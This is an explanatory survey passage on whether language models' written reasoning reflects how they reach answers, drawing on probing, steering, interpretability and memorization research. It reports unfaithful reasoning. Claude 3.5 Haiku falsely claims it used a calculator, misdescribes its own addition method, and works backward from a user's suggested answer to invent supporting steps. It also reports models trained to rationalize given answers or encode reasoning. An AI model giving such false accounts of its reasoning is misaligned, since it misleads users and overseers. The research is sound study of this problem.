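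Researchers can test directly whether an answer depends on the chain of thought by editing the chain. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a test in which researchers cut the chain off after each sentence and ask the model for its answer. If the model answers 260 after only "Seattle has 20 sheep", the later sentences of the full chain were probably post-hoc reasoning, written after the answer was in effect settled.

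Another test is to change a step in the model's written reasoning and let the model continue. The clearest results come from a task where every correct step is known in advance. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had models track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the arrangement after each one. Suppose the boxes contain B, A, C, D after the first swap, but Xin changes the text to C, A, B, D. The next swap exchanges the last two boxes. A model that relies on the text will write C, A, D, B, whereas one that has tracked the boxes internally can write B, A, D, C.

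The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, followed the edit to the end in 16 to 18 percent of cases, and the largest one tested, with 14 billion, did so in 97 to 100 percent. Small models often fail to follow an edit because they can't track the boxes at all. But even on problems where the smallest model's own steps had been correct up to the edit, it followed the edit only 39 to 44 percent of the time.

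The larger models depended on their written reasoning because they had no other way to solve the task. When they had to answer without it, no model did better than chance (1 in 24) on problems with four or more swaps. With two swaps, the best model was right 58 percent of the time.

Editing the written reasoning has less effect on tasks where a model has another way to reach the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B then gave a wrong answer.

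| Questions | Accuracy before the edit | Wrong answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The rows are not fully comparable, because the researchers changed numbers in GSM8K and inserted false statements in the other two. When they also changed numbers in a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, the model gave a wrong answer 64.5 percent of the time, so difficulty matters more than the type of edit.

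Jia and Mu conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. The 3.9 percent figure could have other explanations. GSM8K is public, so a model that has memorized the answer could repeat it regardless of the written reasoning. A model could also skip the corrupted step, return to the numbers in the question and write correct steps from there. Its answer would then depend on written reasoning, but not on the part the researchers changed.

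Reasoning models often recover in this second way. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine such models on problems that all nine had solved. The edits ranged from rewording the text to inserting random characters or a false mathematical fact. In most settings, the models still solved nearly every problem in at least five of eight attempts.

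Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions lengthened some reasoning chains by more than 200 percent, and the models often wrote expressions of doubt such as "wait" before correcting course. Rewording the chain in another style removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy, although the content stayed the same. This suggests that the written reasoning affected the answer.

### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning starts

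Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked at models' activations to find out whether a model had an answer before it wrote anything. They tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from a few premises.

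Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the team recorded the activations at the colon. From 500 training questions, they calculated the average activation for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and the average for those it went on to answer "no". The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *w* = μ(yes) − μ(no). For a new question, the probe's score is the cosine similarity between its activation and *w*, which is higher when their directions are closer.

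The standard measure of such a probe is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two "yes" questions score 0.8 and 0.3, and two "no" questions score 0.5 and 0.1. The "yes" question scores higher in three of the four possible "yes"–"no" pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

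The team also edited the chain of thought for 50 correct answers per model and task, replacing it with either three dots or a similar chain that implied the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUC before the reasoning | Answers changed by deletion | Answers changed by a misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
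| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Deleting the written reasoning changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and both exceptions were on the sports task. On the anachronisms task, the probe was almost perfect and deleting the reasoning seldom changed the models' answers, yet misleading reasoning changed most of them. An answer that is available early can therefore still change.

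Writing out the reasoning helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65 to 90 percent. The probes were weaker on this task, which fits with the model working out some answers as it wrote. Deleting the reasoning rarely changed the answer, however, which fits less well. Part of the reason may be that the deletion test left the reasoning in the prompt's solved examples, whereas the accuracy comparison removed it there too.

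A probe could reach a high AUC even if the model hasn't chosen an answer. It might detect something about the question that implies the answer, such as that a combination of facts is impossible. Cox and colleagues favor this reading. When they translated the probe directions into words, they tended to get general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answer labels.

### Pushing the model toward the other answer

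To test whether the direction *w* affects the answer, Cox and colleagues used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes:

new activation = old activation + α × w.

A positive α pushes toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". The team increased the strength in steps of 2, up to 20 as long as the output stayed readable. For comparison, they added random directions of the same length at right angles to *w*, because a strong enough push in any direction can reduce a model to guessing, which would change about half of its yes-or-no answers. Steering along *w* changed more answers than the random directions did in every case, and the difference was largest in the biggest models.

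The steered models often wrote text to match the new answer. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to call a sentence about him plausible. The researchers call such invented premises confabulation. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest.

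Many of the steered answers were incoherent. In a random sample of 200, a language model labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as having true premises but an unsupported conclusion, and 108 as having false premises and an unsupported conclusion. It gave the same label on a second run about 82 percent of the time.

The team steered the model at every position after the prompt, including the words of the final answer, so some changes may come from steering those last words directly rather than from altering an early judgment. Invented premises are harder to explain this way because they appear earlier in the text. However, they show only that steering can make a model invent premises, not how often models do so without it.

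The results also may not carry over to reasoning models. In gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the probe's AUC was much lower on every task except anachronisms, and steering along *w* changed barely more answers than steering along the random directions. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models determine more of the answer while writing, although the steering method may also be too weak for these models.

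### Why an early answer is not proof of copying

One of the anachronism questions describes a man speaking into an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model can use latent reasoning, combining the dates of the battle and the iPhone's invention before it writes a word. A later explanation that cites both dates would then be post-hoc but accurate. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* notes that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. The model might instead have learned that phones don't belong in scenes from the Second World War, which would be pattern completion, or have seen the sentence in training. Decoding "yes" with a probe at the colon doesn't show which of these produced the answer.

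An early answer is stronger evidence of copying when the model could not have worked it out without writing. If one forward pass is enough to solve the question, the model would have the answer early whether it inferred or copied it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The models in Xin's task could not handle four swaps without writing. If one of them consistently had the right answer to such problems before its first written step, it would probably have copied the answer from the prompt or memorized it in training.

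This limit changes as models improve. GPT-6 Astra can combine more facts from memory than earlier models, so an early answer to a multi-hop question would have suggested copying in an older model but is only weak evidence of it in Astra.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a model strongly favors an answer before it reasons, the reasoning usually leaves that answer unchanged, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when the initial preference was weak. So counting unchanged answers is a poor way to find unfaithful reasoning, because it mainly picks out questions where the model already strongly favored an answer.

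### Models trained to justify a given answer

It is hard to tell whether a test for post-hoc reasoning works, because nobody knows for certain which of an ordinary model's chains of thought are post-hoc. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) built models for which this would be known. They trained OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on 5,000 problems from each of three tasks, such as counting business days between dates. They included the correct answer in each prompt and trained the model to write out a full solution anyway.

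Their test, called necessity, compares the probability of the answer with and without the chain of thought:

necessity = (log p_with − log p_without) ÷ −(log p_with + log p_without).

A value near 0 means the model does about as well without the text, and a value near 1 means it needs the text. The test worked as intended, since necessity fell below its starting value during training in the models that learned to justify given answers.

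The necessity scale can mislead when a model is nearly certain. If removing the chain lowers the probability of the answer from 0.99 to 0.90, necessity is 0.83, even though the model would almost always answer correctly without the chain. If the probability falls to 0.01 instead, necessity is only slightly higher, just under 1.

The trained models were also an easy case for the test. When Liu and colleagues measured necessity, they removed the chain of thought but left the correct answer in the prompt, so the model only had to copy it. The result shows that the test can detect reliance on an answer in the prompt. An answer stored in the weights would be a harder case, because the model would have to recall it.

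The team also trained two other kinds of model. One wrote its reasoning in a code, and rewording that reasoning reduced the probability of its answers. The other wrote reasoning about an unrelated task, and replacing that text with other irrelevant text made less difference than it did in the original model. Both were hard to train without losing accuracy, which may have distorted some of the measurements.

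Developers create a similar situation when they produce training data by giving a model a question and its answer and asking it to write the reasoning that connects them. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that the visible answer influences the reasoning the model writes, and that trying to suppress this influence strengthened it. Having the model first write an abstract outline of the reasoning worked better.

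## What internal measurements show

A probe may find an answer inside a model before the model writes anything, but it doesn't show how the model produced that answer. To learn that, researchers try to identify the components responsible. They best understand how models copy from the prompt, which is one of the simplest things language models do.

### How a model copies from its prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and, a sentence later, contains the word "Aunt" again. Even a transformer with two layers can continue it with "Sally". The component that does this is an induction head, an attention head that completes the pattern

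[A][B] … [A] → [B].

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that an induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. The earlier head adds information to each position about the token just before it. If the text contains "Aunt Sally", the position of "Sally" also carries the information that "Aunt" came before. When "Aunt" appears again, the induction head attends to that position and raises the probability of "Sally". It does this for any pair of tokens, even two that never occurred together in training, so it is a general procedure and not a table of stored phrases.

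Researchers find induction heads with random tokens, because the model can't have learned the continuation in training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, wrote out 50 random tokens twice in a row and calculated

induction score = Σ (attention from token *i* of the second copy to token *i* + 1 of the first copy),

divided by the head's total attention, so that the score lies between 0 and 1. A head that always puts 80 percent of its attention on the token that came next the first time scores 0.8. Olsson and colleagues also required the head to raise the probability of the token it attends to.

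The 2022 paper proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, defined as a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. It measured this ability by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token of a text with the error at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, the ability improved sharply early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the team changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced the ability.

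Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as strong and causal only for small models built entirely from attention layers. For large models, their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was correlational. They also suggested that the heads can match approximate patterns, so that a model continues A with B after seeing a similar pair, A* and B*, which would be closer to analogy than to copying.

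### Heads that copy meanings and heads that carry a task

Later work attributed this ability to several kinds of head. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy a whole word at once. They put a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"), after a series of random tokens, repeated the series, and recorded each head's output just before the word was due to appear again. They then inserted that output into a run on a prompt without the word. Some heads' outputs raised the probability of "ax", the token after next, so they must have carried information about more than one token. These concept-copying heads mostly attend to the end of the earlier word, whereas token-copying heads attend to the earlier copy of the next token.

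In Llama-2-7B, switching off the token-copying heads left the model unable to repeat nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Switching off the concept-copying heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect verbatim copying. With either set of heads switched off, the model could still repeat ordinary English words. The results for Pythia 6.9B, another open model, were less clear.

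With 32 token-copying heads switched off, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a Python loop, wrote a one-line equivalent. A change of wording is therefore weak evidence that a model has done more than copy.

Yin and Steinhardt studied function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Suppose the examples pair words with their opposites. The researchers average a head's output over many such prompts. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that these no longer demonstrate the task, and insert the average output. The head's score is

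p(correct answer, average output inserted) − p(correct answer, nothing inserted).

Researchers switched off induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, then measured how well the models learned tasks from ten examples. Removing induction heads seemed to do considerable harm at first. But heads that score high as one kind tend to score fairly high as the other, so the researchers repeated the test and spared the top 2 percent of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

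This is consistent with part of the 2022 paper. On that paper's measure, the difference in error between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though their lead shrank as models got larger. The two papers used the same name for different abilities. Many function-vector heads also began as induction heads and changed during training, but none changed in the other direction.

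Activity in a copying head therefore does not show that the answer was copied. A head with a high induction score has copied random tokens in a test, but it may do something else in ordinary text. Even when it does copy, it may be copying a premise, such as the 20 in the sheep problem. The same head might also be active if the model were copying "260" from a solved example.

A model can work out an answer and still copy its output from the prompt, and multiple-choice questions are an extreme case of this. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, when the Second World War ended, and it chose option B, 1945. Its last step was to copy the letter from the prompt, as it would have done whether it had recalled the date, worked it out or guessed. To show that an answer was copied, researchers have to show that the attention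 head doing the copying attended to the answer itself and that nothing earlier in the computation selected that answer by other means.

### Recitation and lucky guesses

Induction heads copy from the prompt, but a model can also reproduce text from its training. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, could continue perfectly for 50 tokens. They shortened each prompt until the model stopped reciting, to find the token at which it left the memorized text. They then used activation patching to look for the smallest set of connections that controlled whether the model chose the memorized continuation at that token, and for the set that controlled whether it kept to that continuation.

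The connections that start a recitation and those that keep it going each made up at most 5 percent of the model's connections. The first set could also keep a recitation going, but the second could not start one. Changes that blocked recitation on Wikipedia text also worked on code, emails and web pages, whereas changes that caused recitation carried over less well. If larger models work the same way, a general signal for stopping recitation should be easier to find than a general sign that one has begun.

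An exact match with the training text may not involve recall. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, examined passages for which Pythia models, given 32 tokens, produced exactly the next 32. Many of these continuations were easy to predict from the prompt, for example because the passage repeats itself. The team trained small image-recognition networks to sort the passages by the model's attention patterns, and tried 54 ways of grouping them. The best had three groups: not memorized, guessed and recalled. Its lowest F1 score for any group was 0.89, compared with 0.65 for an earlier scheme with four groups. Three groups are easier to tell apart than four, but the best three-group scheme still scored higher than every four-group scheme after the team corrected for this.

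Guessing here means completing a pattern, even though the result is identical to a training document. Guessed passages showed characteristic patterns in the model's lower layers. Recalled passages showed theirs in the upper layers, where the model relied on links between neighbouring tokens. However, the classification is less direct evidence of mechanism than it seems, because the team defined the guessed group partly by repetition within the text, and repeated text produces a visible attention pattern whatever the model does with it.

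### Tracing the step from Dallas to Texas

To identify intermediate steps, researchers need to know which parts of the model represent which concepts. Individual units are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the parts of each layer that process each position in the text separately. This network uses millions of units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. Replacing the original parts with these features produces what is called a replacement model.

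For a single prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active features affect one another and the next token. The strength of a connection from feature *s* to feature *t* is

A(s→t) = activity of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*.

If a Dallas feature has an activity of 2 and its weight to a Texas feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.0 to the Texas feature. The Texas feature's total input is the sum of all such contributions. Full graphs can have millions of connections. Removing the least influential parts typically cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group related features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by changing the features' activity there.

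Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital features together led to the answer "Austin".

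The team then tested each link. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. The model then named the capitals of other states. When the team suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model answered with something other than a capital.

The most informative test changed the intermediate step. The team recorded which features represented California when the prompt mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Because the prompt still mentioned Dallas, a stored link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer.

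The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, the shortcut that researchers try to exclude from two-hop questions. The shortcut operated alongside the two-step route in the same forward pass, so a single answer can come partly from inference and partly from a learned association. The California test does not show how much each contributed, because a strong enough intervention towards California could also override the direct link.

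### Arithmetic with real, invented and backward steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the size of the sum, with a feature for results near 92. The other worked out the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and indicates a result ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is valid, but the graph showed that the model had used a different one.

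The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is in effect an entry in a memorized addition table. The model still made an inference, because it combined this entry with an estimate of the sum's size to produce a sum it did not need to have memorized. The same feature was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year, 1995, from features related to the journal's founding around 1960. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998, which would not be expected if the model were recalling a stored citation.

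In another example, the model completed (4 + 5) × 3 with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer 9 but also contributed to the multiplication, and features that detected the type of expression promoted using 9 as an intermediate result. The model used the 9 without writing it down, which is latent reasoning.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three cases in which the model wrote out its steps.

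| Problem | What the model wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | A calculation of the root | The model computed the square root of 64 |
| Cosine of 23,423 | That it had used a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| The same cosine, then multiply by 5; the user suggests that the result is 4 | A cosine of 0.8 | The model divided 4 by 5 |

In the second case, the model had no calculator and seems to have guessed, although the team notes that it might have performed a calculation the graph missed. In the third, it started from the user's answer and divided 4 by 5 to find the intermediate value that would lead there. A reader would see a cosine, a multiplication and a result that agreed with the user's, but the model had copied that result and worked backward from it to produce the step that appeared to support it.

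The team confirmed this by suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5, each of which moved the answer away from 0.8. They also changed the suggested result. In the cosine problem, the written reasoning always arrived at the user's suggestion, while in the square-root problem it was sometimes hesitant but always ended with the correct root. This second test doesn't require access to the model's internals. It shows that the answer follows the suggestion, while the graph shows how the model fitted its steps to the suggestion.

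The researchers had a clear guess about what they would find in these prompts, which made the graphs easier to read. They point out that an audit without one would be harder. The graphs also don't show why the model used the suggestion.

### One direction for reasoning and memory

An attribution graph covers one prompt at a time. Other researchers have looked for a general difference between recall and reasoning across questions. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, propose that this difference is a single direction in a model's activations. They recorded activations at the last token of each question and subtracted the average for memory questions from the average for reasoning questions, as Cox and colleagues did with "yes" and "no" answers. They counted GSM8K and a multilingual version of it as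 reasoning, and two collections of factual and humanities questions as memory. They divided MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, using GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question needed.

In four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the direction separated the two groups across subjects, languages and question formats. For Llama 3 8B, a question's position along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating. Programming tasks, which need both knowledge and reasoning, fell near the middle.

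The team then steered the models towards reasoning on the reasoning questions and towards memory on the others. Gemma 2 9B rose from 29.2 to 44.7 percent on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, but only from 61.9 to 63.5 percent on GSM8K. Most other gains were also a few points, and Mistral 7B did not improve on the multilingual mathematics. The researchers chose the steering strength separately, using validation questions, and compared the results with the unsteered model. Random steering of the same strength would be a stricter comparison.

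Another test used 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered incorrectly and whose position along the direction did not match GPT-4o's rating. Steering raised accuracy from 0 to 21 percent. Accuracy could not have fallen below 0, and any intervention that changed many answers would probably have corrected some.

When Hong and colleagues steered models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, than on GSM8K itself. Steering them slightly in that direction even raised GSM8K scores a little. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and were partly answering from memory. The results fit that explanation, but Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger, so any disruption to calculation might lower accuracy more there.

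A more basic problem with using the direction to tell copied answers from reasoned ones is that GPT-4o rated the questions without seeing how each model answered them. The direction may therefore represent the kind of question asked, such as one that calls for a calculation, even when the model answers from memory.

### Switching off layers, heads and weights

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for separate components for recall and reasoning by comparing activity in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 30 prompts of each type. They then disabled the layers, attention heads and smaller units that seemed to specialise in each task.

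| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random | −2% | −2% |

We would expect this pattern if the two abilities were separate, but the evidence is thin. With 30 prompts of each kind, a 15 percent drop is four or five answers. The abstract refers to three families of models, but the set-up describes only one. The abstract also places recall in the early and middle layers and reasoning in the deeper ones, but the layers that consistently specialised in reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, and those for recall included 17, 19 and 25.

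The prompts are a further problem. In one recall example, the model must name the capital of France. In the matching reasoning example, it is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and must name the continent Paris is in. A model could answer by combining the two statements, by recalling where Paris is, or by copying the only continent mentioned. The other reasoning prompts are puzzles in little-known languages such as Chickasaw, which a model is much less likely to answer from memory. But these puzzles differ from a question about a capital in length, vocabulary and difficulty, so components that respond to any of these differences would appear to specialise in reasoning.

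Merullo and colleagues avoided labelling tasks in advance. In the experiment that removed flat directions from OLMo-2, they split each weight matrix into pieces, each of which links one direction in the input to one in the output. They estimated a piece's curvature as

curvature ≈ λ × μ,

where μ measures how active the input direction is over a large sample of text, and λ measures how sensitive the prediction error is to the output direction. In one layer, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23 percent more strongly to memorized passages than to other text. The most curved tenth responded 26 percent more strongly to the other text.

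The team could apply the same measurement to the text of any task, and the tasks that relied most on flat directions tended to lose the most accuracy when the team removed those directions. These tasks included arithmetic but not logic, whereas Hong and colleagues group school mathematics with logic.

The addition example suggests how both could be right. Removing a narrow component, such as the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, would make the model add 36 and 59 incorrectly, but a direction that represents the type of problem could still group that sum with logic problems.

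### Memorized answers that use the reasoning machinery

These three studies each compare different questions, so they can't show what changes when a model memorizes the answer to a question it could have worked out. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) created that situation. They trained small transformers from scratch on sums of four-digit numbers and on two-hop questions about invented people, and gave 5 percent of the training questions wrong answers. For example, the answer given for 3012 + 2473 might be 7143 instead of 5485. A model can learn to give 7143 only by memorizing it, so a stored answer is easy to tell from a calculated one.

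The models first learned to calculate. Early in training, they gave the correct first digit for nearly all the sums that had wrong answers in the training data, although the data never showed that digit for those sums. After about 5,000 steps, they began to give the memorized answers instead, but they continued to solve new problems almost perfectly.

Du and colleagues then found that, on the sums with memorized wrong answers, the model was still calculating the correct first digit and then replacing it with the memorized one. They used a method called the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into an answer as if that layer were the last. The second-to-last layer gave the correct digit about half the time and the memorized one about 10 percent of the time. At the last layer, the figures were close to 0 and 100 percent.

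In the two-hop task, models had to answer questions such as who Adam's mentor has a crush on. The mentor, Drew, is the bridge, and a model that has memorized an answer to the whole question shouldn't need to identify him. When the team removed information about the bridge from the activations, the probability of correct answers to new questions fell, as expected, but the probability of the memorized wrong answers also fell substantially. The memorized answers therefore depended partly on the intermediate step.

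For addition, the team traced the change to small adjustments in individual units. One unit was active for sums in certain ranges, including 7000 to 9000. The model then memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, whose true sum is 7564. Afterward, the unit's activity on that problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, though its general pattern stayed much the same. When the researchers restored the units' earlier activity, the model lost many of its memorized answers but still solved new problems.

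These results weaken two common kinds of evidence that a model inferred its answer. Finding an intermediate value in a model's activations does not show that the answer followed from it, since the small models computed the correct digit and then gave another. A worse answer after the value is removed does not show this either, because removal also worsened memorized answers. Replacing the value, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas, is a stronger test. If the model had memorized "Austin" and used Texas only as a cue, replacing Texas with California might have made "Austin" less likely, but it would not by itself have produced "Sacramento".

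Du and colleagues don't claim that calculation always comes before memorization, and they mention grokking as a case where the order is reversed. The models also had only four or eight layers. Large models learn most facts from many different texts rather than from one arbitrary label, so they may store memorized facts in other forms.

Whether recall and reasoning appear separate depends a good deal on what researchers count as each.

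| Study | Memory | Reasoning | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Factual questions | School mathematics and exam questions rated by GPT-4o | One direction separates them |
| Fartale and colleagues | Facts such as capital cities | Language puzzles and short deductions | Largely separate components |
| Merullo and colleagues | Recited training passages | Logic problems | A continuum, with facts and arithmetic in between |
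| Du and colleagues | Wrong answers learned in training | Sums and two-hop questions | Memorized answers use the reasoning components |

The findings in the second and last rows conflict. If memorized answers generally depend on the components that do the reasoning, disabling those components should damage both recall and reasoning, but Fartale and colleagues found little damage to recall. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Naming the capital of France takes no intermediate step, whereas every question that Du and colleagues used could also be solved by calculation or by joining facts. Their study is better controlled because the memorized and calculated problems were of the same kind and differed only in the answers supplied during training.

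### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these graphs capture only a small part of what the model was doing. The Dallas graph shows that two-step inference can occur inside a language model, but not how often it does. If a graph reveals no intermediate step, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't use one.

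Part of the difficulty is that the replacement model only approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for an 18-layer model on prompts that excluded the easiest cases, and the best one predicted the same next token as the original on half of them. For each graph, they add a correction that makes the two models' outputs identical, but the same output can come from a different mechanism. To check for this, they made matching changes in both models. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged increasingly over the layers after that.

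The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. One prompt asked for harmful software using scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model recognised the request it refused.

The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they show what information moved from one position to another but not why the model attended to that position. For the Aunt Sally sentence, the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the predicted "Sally" and leaves out the matching "Aunt" that explains the choice. For the question about the Second World War, it traces the letter B to the option marked B but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further experiments found features that were active on correct options and influenced the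 answer, but the researchers could only guess at the rest of the process. Copying from the prompt, the behaviour that induction heads explain best, works through attention, so this method is weakest at explaining it.

Both of the best-known teams in the field have since lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey explains that the team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms completely, but this has proved difficult. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the urgency is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. For example,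 Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no visible reasoning, so its output reveals less about how it reached an answer.

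## Tracing an answer back to the training text

Measurements inside a model show what it does when it answers, but not where it learned to do so. To find that out, researchers can search the training text, if the developer has published it. The Allen Institute for AI has published the training text for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo 2's training text in a few seconds and highlights the parts of an answer that occur there word for word.

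In one example, the model correctly solved a problem from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. The tool found one line of the solution in the training text, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things out of 10. This match is weak evidence of copying, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because anyone who writes out that calculation in standard notation will produce much the same line. The tool's developers warn against treating matching documents as causes of the output.

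### Deleting the match and training again

A stricter test is to delete the matching text and train a new model. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to 2.8 billion weights in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They collected 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy from the training text and trained again from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40 percent of the passages. When the team deleted all text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the models could complete about 1 percent.

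Some of these passages had near-copies elsewhere in the training text, and others followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. So a model can reproduce a passage without having stored the document that a search finds.

Finding no match is also only weak evidence that a model did not copy. In a second experiment, the team took recent texts that the models had probably never seen and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each, for example by replacing about half of the tokens at random. After training on such versions, even a model with 0.5 billion weights could reproduce one of the originals word for word, although no garbled version shared a long run of tokens with that original.

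### Comparing the true prompt with unrelated ones

Some phrases are likely to appear almost anywhere. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model may continue with "John Doe" simply because that is a common placeholder name. They count a passage *s* as memorized only if it is both probable after the text *p* that preceded it in training and much less probable elsewhere:

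P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) ÷ P(s) > n.

P(*s*) is the average probability of *s* after 5,000 prompts drawn at random from the training text. The threshold *m* is 0.01 for names of four tokens, and *n* is the average ratio for passages known to be easy to predict. Suppose a model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.06 after its true prompt and 0.02 after unrelated ones, a ratio of 3. A product code with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.00002 has a ratio of 3,000. If *n* is 10, only the code counts as memorized.

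In the largest models of two open families, LLaMA and OPT, 55 to 90 percent of the passages that met the first condition failed the second. To check the measure, the researchers trained small models with and without each of 50 passages. The ratio correlated at 0.71 with the effect of leaving the passage out, so it accounts for about half of the variation in that effect.

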